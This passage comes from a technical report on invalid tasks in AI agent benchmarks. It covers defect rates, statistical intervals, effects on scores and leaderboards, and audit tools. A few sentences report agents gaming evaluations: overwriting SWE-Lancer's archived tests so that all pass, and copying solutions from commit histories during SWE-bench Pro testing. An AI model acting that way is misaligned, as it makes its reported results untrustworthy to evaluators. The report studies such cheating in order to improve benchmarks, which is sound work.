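| Wrong verdicts among all verdicts | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Wrong verdicts among failures | 8 of 28 | 29% |
| Faulty tasks among those the agent failed | 12 of 28 | 43% |

All four rates are correct. The survey of 168 benchmarks measures the first kind, Vaghasiya and colleagues measure the second, and Dong and colleagues measure the third. OpenAI's 59.4% is close to the fourth kind because it comes from tasks that a model often failed.

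Multiplying the error rate among failures by the share of attempts that fail gives wrong failures as a share of all verdicts. If an agent fails half of its attempts and 15.3% of those failures are wrong, wrong failures make up about 7.7% of all verdicts. Any wrong passes would add to that.

### Why τ-bench has rates from 0% to 62%

Audits of the τ-bench family report different defect rates partly because they cover different domains. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that about 10% of verdicts were wrong in retail, while Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known issues in 24 of 50 airline tasks. Outcomes were wrong in 36% of the airline answer keys, compared with 7% of the retail keys.

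Cuadron and colleagues found that 46% of retail requests lacked detail, almost five times the rate of wrong verdicts in retail. But a vague request causes a wrong verdict only when the agent's choice differs from the answer key's. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score is roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail. A perfect agent would therefore fail about 15 airline tasks and nine retail tasks, far fewer than the number with vague requests.

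Even two audits of verdicts can differ in their tasks and criteria. Im estimates that τ²-bench's checker was wrong on about 18% of attempts, but that sample included airline tasks, and the annotators also judged whether the agent had followed the company's policy.

The defect rate also depends on which release was audited. The developers have since changed the scoring of many airline tasks, so Princeton's 48% no longer applies to the current version. None of the audits in the table covers the corrected airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench. The banking domain added in that release has no rate either. Wang and colleagues, who developed SENTINEL, list their repairs to the banking domain's 97 tasks but do not report how many tasks were faulty.

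### How serious a fault has to be

The threshold for a defect can change a rate several times over. Three benchmarks had both an automated audit by Auto Benchmark Audit and a review that involved people:

| Benchmark | Automated: major issue | Automated: any issue | Review involving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.2% | 11.4% | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 11.6% | 31.1% | 27.4% and 34.1% |
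| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6% | 27.0% | 31.5% |

Judged by major issues alone, these benchmarks seem much less flawed than the other reviewers thought. Including minor issues brings the figures for SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench close to those reviewers' figures. Wang and colleagues may therefore classify as minor much of what OpenAI and the Terminal-Bench maintainers considered broken. This is a guess, because the totals could be similar even if the reviewers flagged different tasks.

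The measured defect rate also depends on what evidence the auditor has. The automated figures above come from reading only the task files. For eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also let the tool read records of agents' attempts, and the share of tasks with a major issue rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points. With the files alone, the tool had caught only about half of the major issues it found with the records.

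Dong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the screenshots from their trajectories. GPT-5.5 then recognized 8 correct attempts among those scored as failures, down from 14, and Claude recognized 6, down from 10.

Judges with the same evidence also disagree. On the 104 failures that both models and both groups of people reviewed, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each marked 13.5%, and the other group marked 20.2%. These failures were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the two models.

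### How precise the rates are

When auditors review only a sample, chance also affects the result. If they find *x* errors in *n* cases, then $\hat p = x/n$ is the observed rate, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true one:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Verdicts reviewed | Wrong | Observed rate | 95% interval |
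|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 11 of 112 | 9.8% | 6% to 17% |
| MCP-Atlas | 12 of 89 | 13.5% | 8% to 22% |
| BFCL v4 | 40 of 200 | 20.0% | 15% to 26% |
| LiveMCPBench | 29 of 95 | 30.5% | 22% to 40% |
| Computer use, failures only | 23 of 150 | 15.3% | 10% to 22% |
| WebArena, failures only | 5 of 23 | 21.7% | 10% to 42% |
| WorkArena, failures only | 0 of 24 | 0.0% | 0% to 14% |

The 10.2-point difference between BFCL and τ²-bench is probably real, even though their intervals overlap slightly. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 points, but the two audits used different agents. WorkArena had no errors in 24 cases, but a benchmark in which one failure in ten is wrong would produce the same result about 8% of the time.

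Narrower intervals take a lot of work. To measure a rate near 20% to within 3 points, auditors would need about 683 randomly chosen cases. Reviewing them at the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' review would take about 123 hours of expert time.

The formula assumes the cases are a random sample. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 200 BFCL tasks from more than 3,000. They reviewed 112 of the 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench, so the choice of tasks hardly matters there, and the interval instead gives a rough idea of how much the count might change if the same agent tried the tasks again.

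A review of every task, such as the one that flagged 24 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, has no sampling error. Its uncertainty comes from the reviewers' judgment, which the formula does not account for.

It also doesn't suit the survey's 20.6% for agentic tasks. If all 3,337 tasks were independent, the interval would be 19% to 22%. But tasks in one benchmark often share an author, a checker and an environment, and the rates for individual benchmarks in this group range from 0% to 46.5%. The rate for a 24th benchmark could easily fall outside that narrow interval.

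### Which classes have a usable rate?

Few auditors sorted their findings in a way that fits the five classes of defect. These are the most informative figures:

| Class | Available rates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 14.0% of ConFETTI's keys; wrong outcomes in 36% of τ-bench's original airline keys and 7% of its retail keys | A rate for BFCL and for the corrected τ-bench tasks |
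| Underspecified request or schema | 62% and 46% of τ-bench's original airline and retail requests; 17% of ConFETTI's conversations needed editing | A rate for tool schemas alone |
| Faulty checker | 10.7% of failures in computer use; strict tests in at least 9.8% of SWE-bench Verified | A rate for tool-calling suites that excludes wrong keys |
| Faulty harness, environment or simulated user | In Terminal-Bench 2.0, drift in 13% of tasks and environment problems in 9%; broken tasks behind 4.7% of failures in computer use | A rate for simulated users in English |
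| Leaked answer | 0.9% to 24.3% of questions in six medical sets, for one search agent | Any rate for BFCL or τ-bench |

The best figures for tool calling cover wrong keys and vague requests, but they come from two benchmarks that their authors or users have since corrected. For faulty checkers, the closest figure comes from BFCL's single-turn tasks, where Agarwal and colleagues' more tolerant checker accepted another 2.8% of the calls. This is far below the 20% rate of wrong verdicts in BFCL v4. The 2.8% excludes multi-turn tasks, wrong keys and any wrong calls that both checkers accepted.

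The only error rate for simulated users comes from tests in Japanese. In J-tau's retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed failures to the simulated user in 5% to 11% of all attempts. With English guidelines, the range was 2% to 4%.

Leaked answers are the least measured type of defect. Auditors who use the categories from BenchGuard or Auto Benchmark Audit do not count them, so a low overall defect rate from such an audit is not evidence that a benchmark has no leaks.

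False positives are also poorly measured in every class. Auditors who start from failures cannot find them, and those who start from hard tasks will find few. The best estimates come from coding, where between 4% and 9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks had tests that checked too little. For tool calling, the only figures are Vaghasiya and colleagues' three false positives and Im's estimate of 7.0%, both for τ²-bench.

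## How far do invalid tasks change scores and rankings?

Wrong failures lower an agent's score and wrong passes raise it, so they partly cancel out. Wrong verdicts on 10% of a benchmark's tasks can therefore move a score by less than 10 points. The effect on a ranking depends mostly on whether the checker makes the same errors with every agent.

### The effect on a score and on a gap

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *f* the share of its successes that the checker marks as failures, and *g* the share of its failures that the checker marks as passes. The observed score is

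$$q = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

If two agents, A and B, have the same *f* and *g*, the gap between their scores is

$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(1 - f - g)$$

Suppose the checker rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of failed ones:

| Agent | True success rate | Successes marked as passes | Failures marked as passes | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.0% | 0.5% | 81.5% |
| B | 80% | 72.0% | 1.0% | 73.0% |

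The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5, but Agent A still leads. Apart from chance, two agents can change places only if *f* and *g* add up to more than 1. If the sum were exactly 1, every agent would get the same score.

Both agents in this example score too low, but a weak agent scores too high if its *p* is below *g*/(*f* + *g*), which is one third here. An agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time would score 13.5%.

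A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If the two agents' results were independent, establishing A's lead at the usual 95% level would take about 96 tasks with a perfect checker and about 185 with this one.

### When the errors differ between agents

Rankings can reverse when the checker treats agents differently. Suppose A truly succeeds on 84% of tasks and B on 80%, but A usually writes dates in a format that the answer keys reject. The checker then fails 15% of A's successes and only 5% of B's, and it passes 5% of both agents' failures:

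- A scores 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 72.2%.
- B scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77.0%.

The weaker agent leads by almost 5 points, and adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. In a milder case, Tool-Veritas rejected 9.4% of GPT-4o-mini's successes and 3.1% of GLM-5's in its trial.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, simulates checker errors. Its developers used 1,356 human-labeled verdicts on individual criteria to estimate how often their judging model was wrong. In each of 500 runs, they then changed verdicts at random at those rates and recalculated the ranking. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 always stayed first and second, and no model moved by more than two places. This is good evidence that random checker errors have little effect on this benchmark's ranking. But the simulation used the same error rates for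 every model, so it could not show whether the checker penalizes one model's habits.

### Ceilings and repeated trials

Every agent fails an unsolvable task, so if a share *u* of the tasks is unsolvable, even a perfect agent scores only 1 − *u*, and strong agents look more alike than they are. With 10% unsolvable tasks, an agent that improves from 90% to 99% on the sound tasks goes from 81.0% to 89.1% overall. It fails a tenth as many sound tasks as before, but its total failures fall by less than half.

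Tasks that depend on chance do more damage to pass^k, which requires success in all of *k* trials. The table compares three defective benchmarks on which a perfect agent would score 90% in single trials:

| Defect | Single trial | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks are unsolvable | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% of tasks depend on a random choice between two credit cards | 90.0% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
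| Every attempt has a 10% chance of a wrong failure | 90.0% | 65.6% | 43.0% |

An agent that chooses between two cards at random has a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight trials of a card task, so its expected pass^8 score is almost the same as if the task were unsolvable.

An agent that always picks the first card on file avoids this penalty. If that card is the right one in half of these tasks, the agent scores 90% on all three measures. Always making the same choice makes the agent look more reliable under pass^k, even though it is no better at finding out which card the customer wants.

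### The SWE-bench Pro puzzle

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. If no agent could pass a broken task, no score could exceed about 70%.

If *s* is the score and *b* the share of broken tasks, the model must have passed at least this share of the broken ones:

$$\frac{s - (1-b)}{b} = \frac{0.803 - 0.70}{0.30} \approx 34\%$$

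A score of 80.3% is 587 passes, and the minimum depends on which of OpenAI's counts is right:

| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Broken tasks the model must have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (agent-assisted review) | 531 | At least 56 (28%) |
| About 219 (overall estimate of 30%) | 512 | At least 75 (34%) |
| 249 (engineers' review) | 482 | At least 105 (42%) |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of them, the overall estimate implies that it passed about 58% of the broken ones.

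The vendor Morph's page *SWE-bench Pro* lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which would require passing about two thirds of the broken tasks. The top score it lists from Scale AI's standardized runs is 61.5%, which a model could reach without passing any broken tasks.

Weak tests may explain some of the passes, because OpenAI's definition of "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little. But they can't explain them all if OpenAI's counts are right. Its agent-assisted review found about 30 such tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks. The engineers found about 20, so by their count it must have passed at least 36 of the other 180.

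OpenAI may have undercounted weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks that found lenient tests among the most common problems. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports another audit, by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Ten model configurations each made three attempts at 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, and a judging model reviewed the results. According to that review, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If those were the values of *g* and *f* for every model, no model could expect to score above 76%. That limit may be too low, because the tests may have made fewer errors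 with the top model, the 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, or the judging model may have counted some wrong solutions as correct.

Lucky guesses could also explain many passes. A model that guesses between two readings of a request will match the tests half the time, which is above the 34% minimum. Sometimes it can do better by looking at how the project handles similar cases. However, OpenAI's reviewing agents studied nearby code to separate ambiguity that a programmer could resolve from requirements that nobody could infer. A model is unlikely to guess many of the requirements that nobody could infer.

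A third possibility is that some models have seen the answers. OpenAI found that on SWE-bench Verified, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass underspecified tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during testing.

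One task from the LessWrong audit would be useful for detecting exposure to leaked answers. The project had a bug that made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before the fix. An agent that implements the operator correctly fails these tests, so a pass would suggest that the agent had seen the original code or the tests.

We can't tell from the 80.3% score which explanation is right. We also can't tell whether the score is too high or too low overall, because strict tests may have rejected correct solutions to other tasks. Finding out would require the model's result on each task and a review of its solutions.

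### Repaired τ-bench tasks

Yano and colleagues compared scores on the τ-bench tasks they had repaired with scores on those they had left alone. Each model tried every task three times, in the English original and in J-tau, their Japanese version. Both sets of scores use their corrected rule for empty replies. These are some of the airline results:

| Model | 6 repaired tasks: original | 6 repaired tasks: J-tau | 41 unmodified tasks: original | 41 unmodified tasks: J-tau |
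|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 77.8% | 95.1% | 85.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4% | 72.2% | 93.5% | 83.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 87.0% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.3% | 11.1% | 68.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.7% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 27.6% |

The repairs and the change of language happened together, but the unmodified tasks roughly show the effect of language alone. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 10 points on those, so the repairs may have raised its score on the six repaired tasks by about 60 points. gpt-oss-20b lost 9 points more on the repaired tasks than on the unmodified ones. With six tasks and three trials each, that is a difference of less than two passes in 18 attempts, which could easily be chance.

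The faulty tasks were poor at separating strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on them than gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model, but on the repaired versions GPT-5.6 Sol led by 67 points. This fits the formula, because when *f* is large, 1 − *f* − *g* is small and ability hardly affects the score.

The repairs had a modest effect on the overall airline score because they covered only six tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's nine additional passes in 150 airline attempts raised its score by 6 percentage points.

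On the 12 repaired retail tasks, GLM-5.2's score rose from 44.4% to 77.8% and Qwen3.5-397B's from 69.4% to 88.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 58.3% to 61.1%, and Kimi-K3's fell by 11 points. GLM-5.2's gain may overstate the effect of the repairs because Yano and colleagues used its failures to choose which tasks to examine. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, so its score on those tasks would probably have risen on a second run even without the repairs.

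### Corrected database questions

The largest changes in rank come from text-to-SQL, in which an agent turns a question into a database query and a checker compares the query's result with that of a reference query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of 100 random examples from the BIRD benchmark's development set needed correction. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 background notes. They also changed the data in six examples, because a wrong query could return the right result by accident.

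They then ran 16 agents on both versions. Accuracy changed by between −7% and +31%. These are relative changes. The agent with the largest gain, CHESS, went from 62% to 81%, or 19 percentage points. Some of the changes in rank were drastic:

| Agent | Rank on original examples | Rank on corrected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
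| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

GSR's accuracy rose by 3%, but it still fell nine places because most of the others gained more.

The corrections changed an average of 16.4 of each agent's 100 verdicts from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 8.4 points. Several old reference queries counted duplicates separately when they should have counted them once. CHESS, one of the agents, counted them correctly and was marked wrong. Another agent, SFT CodeS, made the same mistake as the reference in two examples and was marked right until the correction. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections.

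With only 100 examples, each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. But the ranking on the original examples was close to the ranking on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected examples was only 0.32. So the choice of examples is unlikely to explain most of the change, though random variation between runs could have contributed.

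BIRD is an extreme case because nearly half of the sampled examples were faulty. *SALUS* (2026), which analyzes the top 30 systems on BIRD's development set, also recommends caution about small differences among the leaders. Corrections can matter much less on other benchmarks. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed on a sample of difficult images. The correlation was 0.90, measured on a different but similar scale.

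### Leaderboards without the flagged tasks

An evaluator can also remove suspect tasks instead of repairing them. Wang and colleagues did this using the findings of Auto Benchmark Audit, and report that average performance rose by "9.9% and 9.6%" on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. These appear to be percentage points, since their figures and tables give the changes in points. The leading SWE-bench agent's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 11.6 points, or 14.6% in relative terms.

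These gains come from removing every task with a major or minor issue. When Wang and colleagues removed only tasks with major issues, the leading SWE-bench agents gained about 5 points.

The ranks depend on this choice too:

| Submission | Benchmark | All tasks | Without major issues | Without any issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |
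| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
| ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 81.8% (2nd) | 84.9% (2nd) | 88.2% (5th) |
| Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7% (11th) | 83.2% (9th) | 88.4% (4th) |

Warp falls four places to 15th under one rule and rises seven to 4th under the other. The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified keep their places under both, but the scores below them are so close that a few tasks can move an agent several places. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone could plausibly put the two agents tied at 9th and 10th anywhere from 5th to 21st in the SWE-bench ranking. Warp's lower rank is well within that range, and its higher rank is only one place outside it.

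The Terminal-Bench example is more interesting because both submissions use the same model. ForgeCode's lead of 7 points over Terminus-KIRA shrinks to less than 2 when tasks that the auditor considered to have major issues are excluded, and disappears when tasks with any issues are excluded. ForgeCode may handle unclear instructions better, or its approach may happen to suit the tests, but the scores don't show which.

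### Do the defects explain the gains?

Removing tasks that agents usually fail raises their scores even if nothing is wrong with those tasks. If an agent passes a share *r* of the removed tasks, and these make up a share *d* of the benchmark, then

$$\text{new score} - \text{old score} = \frac{d}{1-d}\,(\text{old score} - r)$$

Removing tasks at random doesn't change an agent's score on average, because its pass rate on the removed tasks, *r*, is then about equal to its old score. The recalculated scores for SWE-bench Verified imply that the filter removed about 100 of the 500 tasks, and that the leading agent had passed about a third of those removed. Removing 100 valid tasks of equal difficulty would have raised its score by the same 11.6 points.

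The auditor may also have been biased towards blaming the task whenever an agent failed, because for the recalculated leaderboards it read the agents' attempts and test results. Wang and colleagues tested for this by splitting the flagged tasks into those the agent had passed and those it had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, the auditor flagged at least as many passed tasks when it read the attempts as when it didn't.

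This rules out an auditor that flags every failure, but a weaker bias could still have affected the results. A manual review of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified provides better evidence. It confirmed 92% of them, so most of the major defects seem to be real. But a defective task can also be hard, so an agent that failed it might have failed a repaired version too.

Two further comparisons would help. One is to instead remove equally hard tasks that the auditor considered sound, and see how much of the gain remains. The other is to have an auditor choose the tasks without seeing the agents' results.

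Rescoring that only adds accepted answers is also one-sided, because it can't lower any score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the best model gained 8 points when the checker accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones. It gained only 1 point in another comparison that also removed passes the model had earned with wrong labels.

Repairing faulty tasks avoids part of the problem because hard tasks stay in the benchmark. The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the average score by about 4 points. Removing flagged tasks raised it by more than twice as much, but in a separate study that covered different agents and tasks. On *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the question set Humanity's Last Exam, eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the originally faulty questions.

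## How are invalid tasks found, and what should be done with them?

Some checks for invalid tasks need only a few minutes of computing, while others need several experts for every task. Each check finds only certain defects, so a thorough audit combines several. The table lists seven methods, roughly from least to most effort.

| Method | What it takes | Finds mainly | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
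| Run the reference solution | Minutes of computing | Broken environments; checkers that reject the benchmark's own solution | Wrong keys, underspecified requests, leaked answers |
| Run an agent that does nothing or cheats | Minutes to hours of computing | Checkers that accept too much; answers left in the environment | Anything that makes correct work fail |
| Inspect tasks that every strong agent fails | Stored results and some reading | Impossible tasks, wrong keys, overly strict checkers | Wrong passes; tasks that depend on chance |
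| Read trajectories | About 10 minutes per attempt | Faults in the harness, tools or simulated user; wrong verdicts in both directions | Defects that this agent never ran into |
| Screen results statistically | Results from many agents | Wrong keys and ambiguous requests that trip strong agents as often as weak ones | Tasks that all agents pass or all fail |
| Use a model as an auditor | About $0.01 to $0.80 per task | Contradictions between the request, key and checker | Faults that appear only when the task runs; many leaks |
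| Convene experts | Several people per task | Wrong keys that take specialist knowledge to recognize | Assumptions that the experts share with the author |

### Reference solutions, idle agents and cheating agents

If a task's reference solution fails, the environment probably lacks something or the checker is too strict. Terminal-Bench runs the reference solution of every new task before accepting it. This check is worth repeating after release, because environments change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had stopped working because the websites they used had changed. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 points. That is probably an upper limit, since the 13 tasks are 28% of the section and the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could have passed all of them before the websites changed.

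The check is less informative for τ-bench, whose tools accept some reference actions that break the policy.

Running an agent that does nothing reveals the opposite problem, a checker that accepts too much. Zhu and colleagues used this test to find that an idle agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Terminal-Bench's task reviews also include a more demanding test, in which an agent looks for shortcuts.

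A cheating agent can expose faults in a benchmark, but only those it tries to exploit. For example, SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's files and overwrite them without the password. It could then score 100% without doing any of the work by replacing each test with one that always passes.

### Screening agents' results

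Once several agents have attempted a benchmark, their results can point to suspicious tasks. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for outliers. An easy task that agents consistently fail may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

The tasks that every strong agent fails are a good place to start looking for invalid ones, but they don't include most tasks that depend on chance, such as one where the agent has to guess which of two credit cards to use.

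Someone then has to read the trajectories to find out whether a task is broken or just hard. Reading them is also the most direct way to find a simulated user that doesn't follow its script, since that fault isn't in the task's files. The original τ-bench comes with stored trajectories and a program that uses a language model to explain failures. These explanations may be inaccurate, according to the instructions, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

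Statistical screening compares how strong and weak agents do on each task:

$$D = p_{\text{strong}} - p_{\text{weak}}$$

Here *p* is the pass rate of each group. On a valid task, *D* should be positive, or close to zero if the task is very easy or very hard. A clearly negative *D* suggests a wrong answer key or a checker that penalizes good work.

The six airline tasks that Yano and colleagues repaired would have stood out, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on them than the much weaker gpt-oss-20b.

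For a single task, *D* is very noisy. If 20 strong and 20 weak agents each attempt the task once, the standard error can reach 16 points, so a value of −10 could easily be due to chance. Screening is therefore better for deciding which tasks to read first than for deciding which are invalid. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting outliers, but they don't measure what share of defects this would find.

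### How BenchGuard cross-checks a task

A model can also audit a task before any agent has attempted it. BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues released in April 2026, gives a language model the request, reference solution, checker and environment settings together. In a single call, the model works through six steps:

1. Determine what output the request calls for.
2. Trace the reference solution and check its method, data and output.
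3. Check whether the evaluation script tests what the request asks for and accepts other valid answers.
4. Look for contradictions and missing information in the request.
5. Look for missing software, wrong file paths and insufficient resources.
6. Merge duplicate findings and report the rest with evidence, a severity and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The fourth step ignores details that an agent could look up while working, such as a column's name, and reports choices that the agent could not discover, such as an unstated statistical threshold. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The confidence values are the model's own estimates, so 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such findings are real.

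Tu and colleagues first used BenchGuard on the 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, which its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. They found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed: seven in the requests, four in the reference solutions and one in a checker. Some of these defects made a task impossible to complete.

Given only the task files, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 defects, and the other four models identified seven each. These counts don't show what share of all defects BenchGuard catches, because the audit itself had discovered the 12.

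BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks again and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate issues and compared them with BenchGuard's findings:

| Auditor | Issues matched exactly | Findings | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 24 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 24 | 43 | $2.31 |
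| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 of 24 | 114 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 66 | $5.98 |
| At least one of the five | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 383 | $14.38 |

The 83.3% depends on pooling all the models' reports. Only 15 of the 24 issues had an exact match from at least two models, and only 11 from at least three. Of the 24 issues, 21 were missing or ambiguous details in a request and the other three were wrong answers, so the figure provides little evidence of how well BenchGuard finds faulty checkers or environments.

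Tu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each finding matched an issue raised by an expert. It found 20 exact matches, and two other models found 19 and 17. They also checked the original matches by hand and found no mistakes. Four of the six authors work at Phylo, which published the experts' revisions, but they report that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

### False alarms and new defects

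Of BenchGuard's 383 findings on BIXBench, 272 did not match any expert revision, even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted all of these in under an hour:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring with no evidence of harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Useful clarification that would not affect scores | 44 |
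| Strong sign of a real contradiction | 24 |

The last 24 cover only five possible defects, because different models reported the same problems. In one task, the reference solution silently discards two samples that the request never mentions. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not listed it. In another task, the checker removes the minus sign from a negative answer.

Most unmatched findings on BIXBench were therefore not worth a correction, so counting them all as discoveries would greatly overestimate the number of defects. But a few probably pointed to defects that the experts had missed, and treating those as errors too would underestimate the tool.

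BenchGuard's results also may not carry over to conversational tasks. Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work, so the tool's accuracy on suites like τ-bench is unknown.

### Auto Benchmark Audit's two modes

Auto Benchmark Audit gives the auditor more freedom. One agent downloads the benchmark and lists the files that belong to each task. A second agent can then open and search these files and run commands. It reports each issue with a severity, supporting evidence and a suggested fix.

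In *static mode*, the auditor has only the task's definition, including the request, tests and any reference solution. In *trajectory mode*, the auditor also has records of agents' attempts and the test results. According to Wang and colleagues, trajectory mode works better for finding environments that changed or became contaminated during a run. Auditors find ambiguous descriptions and leaks from the tests mainly in static mode.

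A static audit costs about $0.60 per task on average, so auditing all 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench would cost about $170. Experts working at the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues would need about 50 hours to review one attempt at each task.

To measure precision, reviewers examined 56 major findings from static audits of 12 benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for full agreement is wide, from about 60% to 83%. Minor findings were less reliable, and reviewers fully agreed with 63% of the 30 they examined.

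Terminal-Bench 2 allowed a test of recall, because its maintainers had proposed repairs without using the tool. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from the proposal. The trajectory audit found 14 of them exactly (66.7%) and three more in part. It missed four completely:

- A test accepted only one of two valid ways to build a program.
- Files left in the environment allowed agents to cheat.
- A test required an unchanged database file, which the request never mentioned.
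- A checker used software that could not load valid models.

Recall would be lower under a broader definition of a defect. Wang and colleagues excluded four other repairs, which fixed insufficient resources and broken reference solutions. The audit found nothing matching those either, so including them would reduce its exact recall to 14 of 25, or 56%.

The tool also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' proposal did not cover. Reviewers examined 11 findings from the seven tasks with major issues and confirmed eight, plus one in part. That is a much higher share than for BenchGuard's unmatched findings, but Tu and colleagues sorted all of those, including minor warnings, whereas these 11 came only from tasks with at least one major issue.

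In a direct comparison using Claude Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard each found ten of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench. On BIXBench, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the 24 issues and BenchGuard matched 13. Letting an agent investigate helped only a little, while pooling five models' findings in BenchGuard raised the total to 20. An auditor with a small budget may do better to add a second model than to have the first investigate longer, if someone has time to sort the extra findings.

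### Where experts are still needed

Experts can judge whether a policy forbids a refund, whether a statistical method suits the data, and whether a model's finding matters. But several rounds of expert review missed the confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench, and SWE-bench Verified still had faulty tests after three engineers reviewed each problem.

Experts sometimes make unnecessary corrections too. Tu and colleagues say this was arguably the case in one BIXBench task, where experts changed the question to require a decimal proportion instead of a percentage, although the judging model already accepted both.

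In its SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had the engineers form their own opinions before reading the automated analysis, which made them less likely to simply follow it.

No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label, so the automated filter that selected the tasks seems to have raised few false alarms. If OpenAI had also given the engineers some tasks that the filter had not flagged, the review could have shown how many defects the filter missed and whether the engineers tend to find fault with any task they are given.

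### Repairing tasks

Repairing a task keeps it in the benchmark and can preserve the skill it was meant to test. The largest published repair effort in the τ-bench family came with τ³-bench, which Sierra released on March 18, 2026. In the release announcement, the *τ²-Bench* developers credit many of the revisions to outside audits, especially Amazon's verified version. They also thank users for corrections, including several from Anthropic.

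The README in the *τ²-Bench* repository reports more than 75 fixes. They removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing instructions for when a first choice isn't available. The announcement lists the affected domains as airline, retail and telecom, while the README lists airline, retail and banking.

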